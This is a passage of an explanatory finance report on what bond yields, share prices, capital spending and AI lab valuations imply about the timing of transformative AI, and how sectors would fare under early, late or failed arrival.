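- PIMCO counted only the release days themselves, 43 of them since January 2023. A forward real rate for years six to ten fell by about 100 basis points on those days in total, while rising by about 100 over the whole period.

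PIMCO did not test how often 43 random days would produce the same result, so its count deserves less weight. These studies also share many releases and all use the same bond market, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It does show that the fall in yields does not depend on one choice of window.

The fall in yields around AI releases is less remarkable if yields in this period also tended to fall around Federal Reserve meetings while rising overall. Christensen and Rudebusch found that in three-day windows around the meetings, the r* estimates fell by an average of 23 basis points from their lows, almost as much as around AI releases. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.98 basis points a day around Fed meetings since 2020 and by 1.32 basis points a day around AI releases, but rose by 0.24 basis points a day outside the AI windows.

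### Leaks, other news and uncertain dates

In Andrews and Farboodi's results, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks could explain some of this early fall. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Björkegren notes that information about GPT-5 trickled out for months.

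It is harder to believe that early testers moved the Treasury market two or three weeks in advance, and Treasury trading volumes did not change noticeably around the releases. Yields could also have fallen early because something else was lowering them and the releases merely followed. But Kung and colleagues calculate that almost three-quarters of the fifteen-day fall happened within three days of the releases, which is some evidence against this.

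Unrelated news is a more serious problem. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4, so even a three-day window around GPT-4 catches some of the turmoil. A window of 31 trading days always includes at least one monthly inflation report and normally a jobs report too. Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this in several ways:

- They left out every possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward, but leaving out some sets of two or three made the result insignificant.
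- They controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. The falls remained significant for longer bonds.
- They replaced the random dates with dates of Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic reports and Treasury auctions. The falls were still unusually large for longer bonds.

These checks make it unlikely that a single event or a regular calendar effect caused the whole pattern, but they cannot rule out a slower influence on yields that coincided with several releases.

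Researchers disagree even about when some models were released. Christensen and Rudebusch moved the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024 after checking Google's records. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren dates it to 28 March, almost seven weeks earlier. One wrong date should have little effect on an average of 30 releases, but it could have more effect on the average of a small group.

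The best test would be to apply the same methods to models released since December 2025, which Andrews and Farboodi's sample does not include. If yields fell again around releases of closed models, with the dates and windows fixed in advance, chance would be a much weaker explanation. Such patterns do not always hold in later data. Hillenbrand found that most of the fall in long-term US interest rates between 1989 and 2021 took place in three-day windows around Fed meetings. When Christensen and Rudebusch extended the data to September 2025, they found that none of the rise in yields since 2020 took place in those windows.

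## What share prices and capital spending imply

The share prices of AI companies are hard to convert into a timeline for transformative AI, though many people would look to them for the market's view of AI before they looked at bond yields. Those prices have risen a long way. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But it is not clear whether expecting transformative AI should raise share prices or lower them.

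### Why good news about AI can lower share prices

Under the Ramsey rule, the growth that raises profits also raises the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose dividends grow in line with the economy and there is no risk. A share is then worth its yearly dividend divided by ρ + (γ − 1)g. With impatience (ρ) at 3%, investors would pay these amounts for each dollar of yearly dividends:

| γ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% |
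|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 |
| 1 | $33 | $33 |
| 2 | $20 | $14 |

Chow and colleagues point out that macroeconomists often assume values that correspond to a γ above 1, while financial economists typically assume values that correspond to one below 1. Researchers with conventional assumptions can therefore disagree about whether news of a boom should raise share prices. One estimate, based on people's mortgage choices, corresponds to a γ of 10, at which the same news would cut share prices almost in half.

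The prospect of extinction lowers the value of every share, so investors' fears about AI can offset their hopes for it in share prices, although both raise bond yields in the basic theory. A flat stock market might mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that their hopes and fears cancel out. Chow and colleagues consider this the most important reason not to infer AI timelines from share prices.

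Even a very successful AI company may not keep its profits for shareholders. A government could nationalise it, or competition could pass the gains to customers. Some companies also have duties to people other than their owners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the long-term benefit of humanity. Trustees with no financial stake can elect a majority of its board.

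AI can also damage the older businesses of companies that sell it. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October 2026, wiping out $500 billion of market value, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Search revenue had grown by 12% when analysts expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was taking revenue from search. Faster AI progress might have made that fear worse.

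Finally, the company that gains most may not be publicly traded. This was a bigger problem in 2023, when the leading independent labs were all private. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), a larger sale than SpaceX's (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). OpenAI is still private, and the company that gains most may not exist yet.

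### What the technology firms are spending

Capital spending avoids some of these problems. A firm that fills a data centre with chips needs paying customers within a few years, so its spending reflects what its managers expect in the near future. Those managers are also better placed than most investors to know how much demand there is.

Wachter and Wachter (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026) collected the figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts as of the first half of the year. No company had given a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from signed contracts, leases and statements about demand.

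| Year | Capital spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The shares of GDP are approximate because some of the spending takes place outside the US. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

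Spending has since run slightly ahead of these forecasts. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion in spending by the four largest spenders, excluding Oracle, in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. At the end of October, the four expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, compared with Wachter and Wachter's figure of $690 billion for the same companies. The companies said spending would rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

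These totals leave out some projects. Meta, for example, has only a 20% stake in data centres in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent them once they open.

### How much more productive AI would have to become

Wachter and Wachter asked what managers would have to believe for this spending to make sense. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar earns only its required return after depreciation. In their model, a firm's best amount of capital is proportional to its productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, firms should own twice as much AI capital.

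The calculation starts with how much capital the five firms had before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of it wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what had worn out. That implies a stock of $620 billion. They then treat the spending from 2024 to 2027, a total of $2,452 billion, as the response to one jump in productivity by a factor of m:

- Replacing equipment that wears out in the first year costs $155 billion.
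- Expanding the stock from $620 billion to m times that amount costs $620 billion × (m − 1).
- Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years costs $465 billion × m.

These add up to $2,452 billion if m is about 2.7. The expansion accounts for only about $1,050 billion of that, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment in the larger stock. With a smaller jump in productivity, the investment would lose money.

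The recent increase in spending hardly affects this result, since adding $40 billion for 2026 still gives a factor of 2.7. The assumptions about timing and wear matter more. In the model, firms expand all at once in 2024, but most of the spending comes later. Adding up the investment year by year leaves the firms with about 3.5 times their original capital at the end of 2027. If all the capital lasted six years, as Alphabet expects its servers to, the factor would be 2.3.

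The factor applies to the AI sector, which is only about 3% of the model's economy before the boom. The extra output adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or less than one percentage point a year. That would be remarkable for one technology, but far short of transformative AI. So managers could rationally spend a trillion dollars a year without expecting growth close to 30%.

### Where the larger growth figures come from

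For the more dramatic results, Wachter and Wachter must also assume that in both 2028 and 2029, AI has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size the following year. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite the wide disagreement among forecasters in support. The AI sector's productivity could thus make one, two or three jumps of 2.7 times in total.

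| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the 5% figure comes from the investment data. The others show what would happen if two events, each with a 50% chance, both turned out well. Even the highest, which Wachter and Wachter call the "singularity" scenario, adds an average of about eight percentage points a year, far below the threshold for transformative AI.

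The case without further jumps is bad for companies that sell chips. AI would have become 2.7 times as productive and all the spending up to 2027 would have been justified, but yearly investment would then drop by about 60% because firms would only need to replace worn-out equipment.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices for the years after 2030. In May 2026, the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add a 5% equity premium to the thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7% and round the required real return to 8%. Investors who receive about 1% in dividends must expect the other 7% to come from growth. A jump by a factor of 2.7 adds 169%, so a chance of about 4% each year of such a jump gives average growth of 7%.

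This is the weakest step in the paper, because it attributes all expected dividend growth across the stock market to AI. Subtracting 2% for ordinary growth would lower the yearly chance of a jump to about 2.7%. If investors also required a premium of 3% instead of 5%, the chance would be about 1.6%. The result depends as much on the assumed equity premium, which nobody can observe directly, as on investors' beliefs about AI.

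Nevertheless, the 4% figure shows how uneven the growth might be. In 44% of the simulations, no further jump occurs between 2030 and 2050. Average growth is high because a few simulations contain several jumps.

### Small effects on interest rates, possibly large ones on shares

Wachter and Wachter also calculated what this risk should do to safe rates and the equity premium. In the Ramsey rule, γ measures both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of having much more to spend in some years than in others. Wachter and Wachter separate the two, setting the second at 1 and trying several values for risk aversion. With risk aversion at 3 and a 4% yearly chance of a jump, the results are:

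| Size of the AI sector | Safe real rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No prospect of AI jumps | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| 8% of output | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| 19% of output | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| 39% of output | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| The whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

Wachter and Wachter's abstract reports that the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by three points. Those figures assume that AI has become the whole economy. If AI stays at 8% of output, the safe rate rises by only 0.18 points and the premium by 0.03. Wachter and Wachter think both sets of estimates understate the effect, because consumption would keep catching up after each jump.

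The safe rate rises so little because precautionary saving offsets most of the effect of faster growth. The equity premium rises because shares do best in a boom, when their owners need the money least, so investors will hold them only if they pay more on average.

This part of the paper is in tension with the 4% estimate. When people's dislike of uneven consumption is set at 1, faster growth and higher discount rates cancel out exactly, as in the middle row of the first table. The market's total value is then 49.5 times yearly consumption, with or without the prospect of AI. Under those preferences, the price of the S&P 500 would contain no information about the chance of a boom, although Wachter and Wachter use it to estimate that chance. The model's equity premium without AI is also only 0.39%, compared with the 5% they assume when interpreting share prices.

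### If the firms are spending too much

The factor of 2.7 measures what managers seem to believe, and Wachter and Wachter say it does not show that those beliefs are correct. If managers have overestimated AI, the investments will lose money, share prices will fall and some firms may default on their debts. Investment would then drop, and GDP would grow less than projected.

Firms can also overspend without anyone being wrong about the technology. Suppose the market can support $1 trillion of AI capital, and five firms each build $300 billion because each expects to win 30% of the customers. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together the firms have built 50% too much. Wachter and Wachter cite work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which a winner-take-all race produces this kind of excess.

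If a third of the spending were due to rivalry, the same calculation would give a productivity factor of about 1.9 instead of 2.7. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm, as if each expected to be the only survivor. Amazon would still need productivity to double, and Oracle would need a factor of 6.1. Each firm must therefore be optimistic about its own prospects, but these results don't establish how productive the whole sector will be, since the five firms cannot all be the only survivor.

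A lower required return could also explain heavy spending. The factor of 2.7 depends on the required return staying constant, at 15% in the main version. If it had fallen to 10%, firms would want about 22% more capital even without technical progress, and the productivity factor would drop to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, and the increase in real interest rates since 2023 supports them. But high share prices let companies raise money cheaply, so the spending may partly reflect investors' enthusiasm rather than managers' private knowledge.

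The estimate might also be too low, because managers may be cautious or a dominant firm may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The data therefore do not settle whether AI firms are spending too much, but they show how much has to go right for the spending to pay off.

### Shares as insurance against losing a livelihood

AI shares can be expensive even if investors don't expect high profits. In Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*, investors fear that AI will make them poorer, so they buy AI shares, which would pay most if that happened.

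The model's "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times the original amount, while those of other companies grow to only 1.2 times. With risk aversion of 4, the household's 25% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to it, so AI shares pay their largest dividends when the household most needs the money.

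Even a small chance of a singularity has a large effect on share prices. If the chance is 0.5% a year, AI shares cost 15.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 11.1 times theirs. At 1% a year, the multiples rise to 26.5 and 13.3, making AI shares twice as expensive relative to dividends. The gap is smaller if the singularity might cause extinction, because investors who die can't benefit from a hedge. With a 20% chance that it is fatal, AI shares are 1.7 times as expensive relative to dividends, rather than twice.

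Part of the gap reflects the faster growth of AI shares' dividends, which would make those shares more expensive even if nobody wanted insurance. If the singularity left the household's consumption unchanged, the same equations, at a probability of 1% a year, would give a price of about 11.8 times dividends for AI shares and 9.7 for others, a ratio of 1.2. The need for insurance accounts for the rest of the increase, from 1.2 to 2.

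Chen's model differs from Wachter and Wachter's mainly in who buys AI shares. In both, the shares pay most during a boom. Wachter and Wachter's investors share in the boom, so they demand a higher return for holding an asset that pays when they are already rich. Chen's household loses out in the boom and accepts a lower return because the shares offset some of its losses. Which model fits better depends on how much the people who set share prices rely on their jobs. Wealthy people own most shares, which favours Wachter and Wachter's model. But wealthy investors can still worry that the firms in their portfolio, or their own profession, will lose out.

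An AI system wrote Chen's paper, except for the preface and most of an appendix on how it was made. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. The preface lists remaining faults, including missing citations and a proposition that is incorrect as written. The proposition is about whether households would block AI development, and the results on share prices do not depend on it.

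A more serious limitation is that the model fixes the household's loss regardless of how many AI shares it buys. In reality, people who bought enough would lose less and stop bidding up the price. Chen argues that most of the gains go to equity the public cannot buy, such as founders' stakes and companies that do not yet exist. If so, listing private labs should make insurance easier to buy and reduce the premium on other AI shares. The model also fails to explain the general level of prices, since its ordinary shares cost 10 to 13 times their dividends, while the S&P 500 costs about 94 times.

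### The case that AI shares are a bubble

A bubble is a price higher than reasonable expectations of profit can justify, usually paid by buyers who hope to sell for more. Like Chen's insurance explanation and Caballero's explanation based on rich savers, a bubble implies that buyers of AI shares will earn low returns on average. But if AI displaces many workers, shares that people bought as insurance should do well, whereas a bubble can burst whatever happens to jobs.

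The two leading labs provide the best recent evidence. Anthropic's listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to a company filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's latest target valuation was $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), and its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

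| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion, at its listing | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 19 | 25 |
| Recent growth | Quarterly revenue up twelvefold in a year | Annualised revenue flat for two months |

These ratios are high but not absurd for a company that keeps growing. Suppose Anthropic's new shareholders want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends for five years. The company must then be worth about $2.4 trillion in late 2031. If investors at that time pay 25 times yearly profits, and a quarter of revenue is profit, Anthropic will need revenue of about $390 billion. To reach that, revenue must grow 37% a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100%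 ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026). But *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company has warned that growth may slow sharply.

On the same assumptions, OpenAI would need to grow 45% a year, though it has not grown in the past two months. Landymore reported that its revenue was 20% below what the company had hoped for, its operating loss was $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, and it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. After the revenue news, shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell sharply and the South Korean market also dropped, according to trend's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026).

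Investors could justify either valuation without expecting transformative AI or explosive growth. Revenue of $390 billion would be roughly 1% of US GDP, so a buyer could think the price was fair while expecting Anthropic to become a very large software company and the economy to grow as usual.

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to spend more per year than their current annual revenue. Anthropic has committed $901 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $452 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $110 billion a year, well above its current revenue. OpenAI has commitments of $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), or about $185 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue.

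These commitments are also part of the hyperscalers' case for building. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on contracts to supply OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors stop funding a lab's losses, the lab may be unable to honour such contracts, and Amazon could be left with data centres it built for that customer. The hyperscalers' spending and the labs' plans are therefore not independent signs of strong demand.

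Capital spending already uses most of the cash the largest firms produce. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, the figure was negative for all except Microsoft. Further increases in spending will depend more on borrowing or selling shares, which would leave the firms more exposed if investors lost confidence.

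The main evidence against a bubble is that customers are using what the firms build. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48%, and its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. In the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, firms built more capacity than later demand justified. But some of the current demand comes from labs that are spending investors' money. Payments from businesses and consumers who buy AI only for the work it does would be better evidence, and Anthropic's growth suggests that these are rising quickly.

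The evidence for a general bubble is incomplete. OpenAI's target valuation looks hard to justify unless growth resumes soon. Anthropic's price requires continued success, but not an implausible amount of it. The case for the hyperscalers depends largely on whether the labs can pay their bills.

A crash would not show that transformative AI was far away. Wachter and Wachter compare the present boom with American railways, which grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Owners eventually abandoned more than 60% of the network, but only after decades of use, and income per person nearly tripled during the railway era. Investors in AI have less time, because railway track stays usable for many years while a server lasts four to six. If demand arrives ten years late, the servers will be worn out.

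## Which sectors and assets gain or lose under early, late and failed arrival

Investors in AI face three main possibilities:

- In early arrival, AI transforms the economy by about 2030.
- In late arrival, it does so between 2035 and 2050, after years of useful but less dramatic progress.
- In disappointment, technology firms cut their spending before the returns appear.

The cases can overlap, since a crash in 2028 would not rule out transformative AI in 2045.

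### Chips, power and data centres

Makers of AI chips and memory sell mostly to firms that are expanding, so their sales depend on how fast the number of servers is growing. Suppose a cloud firm owns 100,000 servers and a quarter of them wear out each year. It must buy 65,000 to have 40% more servers next year, but only 35,000 to have 10% more. The slower growth rate cuts its orders by almost half, even though it would still own more servers than it does now.

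Slower progress can hurt chipmakers even if AI never disappoints its users. On 14 September 2026, AI shares fell after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in AI development. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reported that Nvidia lost 3.4%, while more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. South Korea's main index, in which the memory makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix have the most influence, dropped 3.3%. These falls are useful evidence because the news was about the speed of AI progress rather than current demand. But investors were already worried that AI shares were too expensive, and oil prices jumped on the same day.

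Early arrival should help chipmakers at first, because demand for computing power would rise and new chip factories take years to build. The gain might not last if AI designed better chips or found ways to do the same work with fewer of them. With late arrival, chipmakers would probably go through at least one slump first. Memory makers would be especially vulnerable, because one firm's memory chips are much like another's and prices drop quickly when there are too many. Chip shares are volatile even without a slump. During a worldwide fall in mid-July, the chipmaker TSMC lost 7.3% and the Taipei index 6.5%, according to Newsday (2026).

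Power stations and grid connections last for decades, so their owners can wait longer for customers than the owners of servers can. If transformative AI arrives early, owners of sites that already have electricity could charge very high rents. If AI disappoints, losses would depend on contracts. A power company would lose little if its customer had agreed to pay for twenty years whether or not it used the electricity, unless that customer went bankrupt. A company that built before finding customers could lose most of its investment. Investors had a scare of this kind on 5 November, when shares tied to the building of AI data centres led a steep fall on Wall Street, according to Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

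### Cloud firms, labs and their lenders

Cloud firms are safer than their suppliers if AI disappoints, because they can stop buying. The four largest spenders expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. If they halved that, they would keep over $350 billion a year in cash, and their suppliers would lose the same amount in sales. Depreciation on servers the cloud firms had already bought would still reduce their reported profits for several years.

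With early arrival, cloud firms could charge more for scarce computing power, but their older businesses might shrink. Fear of such shrinkage contributed to Alphabet's fall in October. Late arrival may suit cloud firms fairly well, because they have other income and could buy data centres cheaply from rivals that fail.

Most AI labs have no older business to support them. Early arrival would be extremely valuable to the leading labs if they could keep the profits despite competition and government intervention. Late arrival could be almost as bad as failed arrival for a lab that spends more than it earns, since investors would have to fund its losses for another decade. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% on 14 September after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of a slowdown. But Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to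 sell shares to the public, which could explain much of the fall.

A bank that lends to data-centre builders earns only the agreed interest if AI makes them rich, but loses money if enough of them default. Suppose it lends $100 million at 8%, using money that costs it 5%. If everyone repays, it earns $3 million in a year. If borrowers default on a tenth of the loans and the bank recovers 40 cents on the dollar, it loses $3.8 million. It might recover less, because many lenders would be trying to sell used chips at the same time.

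Early arrival would make the data-centre loans safer but could damage a bank's other lending. People who lose their jobs may stop paying their mortgages, and software companies that lose their customers may default. A rise in real interest rates would also reduce the value of the bank's existing fixed-rate loans.

### The October sell-off

CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, shows how debt can turn a fall in investor confidence into a crisis. In the summer of 2026, it said it had to repay $4.41 billion of debt in the second half of the year and another $6.18 billion in 2027. It had a little over $5.5 billion in cash at the end of June, so it had to earn or borrow about $5 billion more by the end of 2027. On 14 October its shares fell 15.5%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street steadies following jarring drops for AI stocks worldwide* (2026).

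Bond yields had just reached their highest levels in years, and Edwards (2026) pointed out in *Buyers step in where angels fear to tread* that this made it more expensive for technology firms to borrow for AI. On 14 October, the day CoreWeave fell, the S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.9%. Investors also learned that day that inflation had accelerated (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026*, 2026). The sell-off then spread to Asia, where the main South Korean index fell 7.6% and the main Japanese index 4.9%, although most US shares rose on 15 October. The Nasdaq fell another 2.15% on 16 October, which the Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026) linked partly to oil.

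Treasury yields also fell on 15 October, with the ten-year yield down nine basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year down ten to 5.43%, even though two reports showed higher inflation than economists expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the declines to fears about economic growth. If firms cut their spending on AI, they borrow less, the economy slows and the Federal Reserve has more reason to lower interest rates. Frightened investors also move money into Treasuries, which they regard as safe.

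The same thing happened two weeks later, on 30 October. Investors bought US bonds because they feared that AI investments would not earn enough, and MSCI's global share index fell 1.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil* (2026). Intel lost 28.6% after publishing its results. *The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026), from a personal newsletter, put the ten-year yield at about 4.93% that afternoon, down from 5.365% on 7 October. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year Treasury by roughly 3%, which is small compared with Intel's loss. By 2 December, the yield was back at 5.07%.

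Whether bonds protect an investor also depends on what triggers the disappointment. If customers lose interest in AI, yields should fall and bonds gain value. If expensive borrowing stops the building boom, as investors feared in early October, bonds lose value first and AI shares follow.

The effect of early or late arrival on Treasuries is unclear. The Ramsey rule implies their prices should fall, but they have risen around AI model releases.

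### Why users may gain more than makers

Suppose a firm pays $100 in wages for work that an AI system can do for $5. If only one company sells such a system, it might charge $60, making $55 and saving the customer $40. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition could push the price down to $8, leaving the seller $3 and saving the customer $92. The technology is equally useful in both cases, but shares in its makers are worth far less in the second.

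In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap open-weight model. Nvidia's shares then fell about 17% in one day. But *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure. The effect was larger for companies short of money, which fits the explanation that cheaper AI helped them most.

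In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023, revised January 2026), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang studied how investors valued potential users of AI. They took 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task took without lowering the quality. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, then used millions of public profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to work out which occupations each company employed. The average company scored 35.4%, according to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*.

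Eisfeldt and colleagues then calculated the return on a portfolio that bought the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth, so general market movements should largely have cancelled out. The portfolio earned about 0.45% a day in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, or 5% in total. In the original version of the paper, they found that the gain had grown to over 9% by the end of March 2023.

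The exposed companies seem to have gained by spending less on labour. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher later advertised 8% fewer jobs and paid 0.6% lower hourly wages. Both effects were stronger where AI could do the main tasks of a job rather than the minor ones. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, noted that analysts raised their forecasts of these companies' earnings but not of their sales. This also suggests lower costs rather than more customers.

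Two weeks of share prices after one event are limited evidence. The period included a US inflation report, and the exposed companies tended to have few physical assets and high valuations, so their shares might have responded unusually to other news. Adjusting for five common influences on share returns lowered the daily gain to 0.35%, which is still large.

Publishing and computing companies gained overall, while finance and transport companies lost. The more exposed companies did better than the rest within finance but worse within real estate. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected new rivals to displace the more exposed real estate companies. In construction and mining, where much of the work is manual, exposure made no significant difference.

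*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measures how each company's share price moves with worldwide growth in AI use. Retailers have the most positive exposure, while health companies and makers of non-durable goods have the most negative. A portfolio that bought the most positively exposed shares and bet against the most negatively exposed earned 0.6% a week. That would compound to about 37% a year, which is too high to expect for long, but the result suggests that gains from AI reach well beyond the companies that make it.

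Users may not keep these gains either. An insurer that halves its office costs before its rivals do can keep the savings as profit. Once every insurer has done the same, competition pushes premiums down and policyholders get most of the benefit. Labour-heavy services should therefore gain only briefly from early arrival. A slower arrival might give the best-run companies longer to profit from being ahead.

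Many companies have yet to benefit much from AI. A review by Harvard's Belfer Center cites a January 2026 Deloitte survey in which 40% of respondents reported cost savings and 20% reported higher revenue. If AI disappoints, these companies would lose some money on failed projects, but far less than firms that built data centres.

### Software firms can lose either way

AI that can do workers' tasks benefits companies that pay for that labour but threatens companies that sell it. If AI can process insurance claims, an insurer saves money, while the outsourcing firm that processed them loses a customer. Software companies that charge per user face a similar problem. A client that halves its staff needs half as many subscriptions, and it might use AI to write its own program instead of subscribing.

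Investors acted on this fear several times in February 2026. During trading on 3 February, the consulting and outsourcing firm Accenture was down 10% and the online-shop software company Shopify 11%, according to investingLive's *It's the worst day of the year in the Nasdaq* (2026). More than half the shares in the S&P 500 were up, led by industries such as energy, basic materials and utilities. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that on 12 February the S&P 500 lost 1.6% and the Nasdaq 2% as investors sold companies they thought AI would harm, and that the advertising software company AppLovin lost nearly a fifth of its value. The data-centre owner Equinix rose 10.4% that day, according to a summary by AllMind AI, though it had also given an upbeat forecast for the year.

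Slow progress can hurt the same companies, because many of them also sell AI services. Suppose an outsourcing firm earns $70 million a year from routine work and $30 million from helping clients install AI. If AI improves very quickly, the firm might lose 60% of its routine work and double its AI work, leaving it with $88 million. If AI falls short of expectations, it might keep all its routine work but lose two-thirds of its AI work to cancellations, leaving it with $80 million. The firm does best if AI improves steadily. Losing a tenth of its routine work while its AI work grows by half would give it $108 million.

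By the end of February, investors were worried about both dangers. Nvidia fell more than 5% one day and 4.16% the next, amid doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst month since March 2025 (Mathur and Chauhan, 2026, *S&P 500, Nasdaq on track for biggest monthly drop in a year*). Investors could be right to sell both software shares because AI works too well and chip shares because it does not earn enough, if AI became very useful and competition kept it cheap.

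### Land, commodities and Bitcoin

If AI can copy skilled labour and robots can build more robots, people may spend a larger share of their income on things nobody can make more of, such as land. People who are ten times richer would bid more for the same coastline. But as with shares, faster income growth may not raise the price of land if investors also require a higher return.

A plot that earns $10,000 a year in rent after inflation is worth $200,000 if rents grow by 1% a year and investors require a return of 6%. If the required return rises to 9%, the value falls to $125,000 unless investors also expect rents to grow faster. A landowner who correctly expects higher rents could therefore still see the land's price fall for years before rents rise.

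Land does not wear out, so it suits a late arrival better than servers do, but it might be in the wrong place. Land with a good power supply could become more valuable, while an office district could lose its tenants if AI replaced the people working there. Governments might also tax land more heavily once wages stopped providing much revenue, since owners cannot move it abroad. If transformative AI failed to arrive, the value of most land should change little, except for sites bought for data centres.

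Commodities such as copper would probably gain from a rapid building boom, because new mines take many years to open. Higher prices would then encourage more mining, and AI might make extraction cheaper or help find substitutes. A late arrival would give producers more time to prepare, so prices might rise less. If transformative AI failed to arrive, data centres would need less copper, but they are only some of its buyers. Oil prices in 2026 are little help in judging AI's effect on oil, because the war with Iran moved them so much.

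Gold does not wear out while investors wait for transformative AI, but it pays no income, so higher real interest rates make it less attractive. It also does not reliably protect investors from a fall in AI shares. According to Waters, gold lost 3.3% on 30 October, the day Intel's shares collapsed.

Many people buy Bitcoin, too, for its limited supply. But its owners rely on cryptography to keep their coins safe, and progress in AI can threaten that protection long before it transforms the economy. Bitcoin fell 29%, from $61,243 on 1 December 2026 to $43,303 on 5 December, according to *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026).

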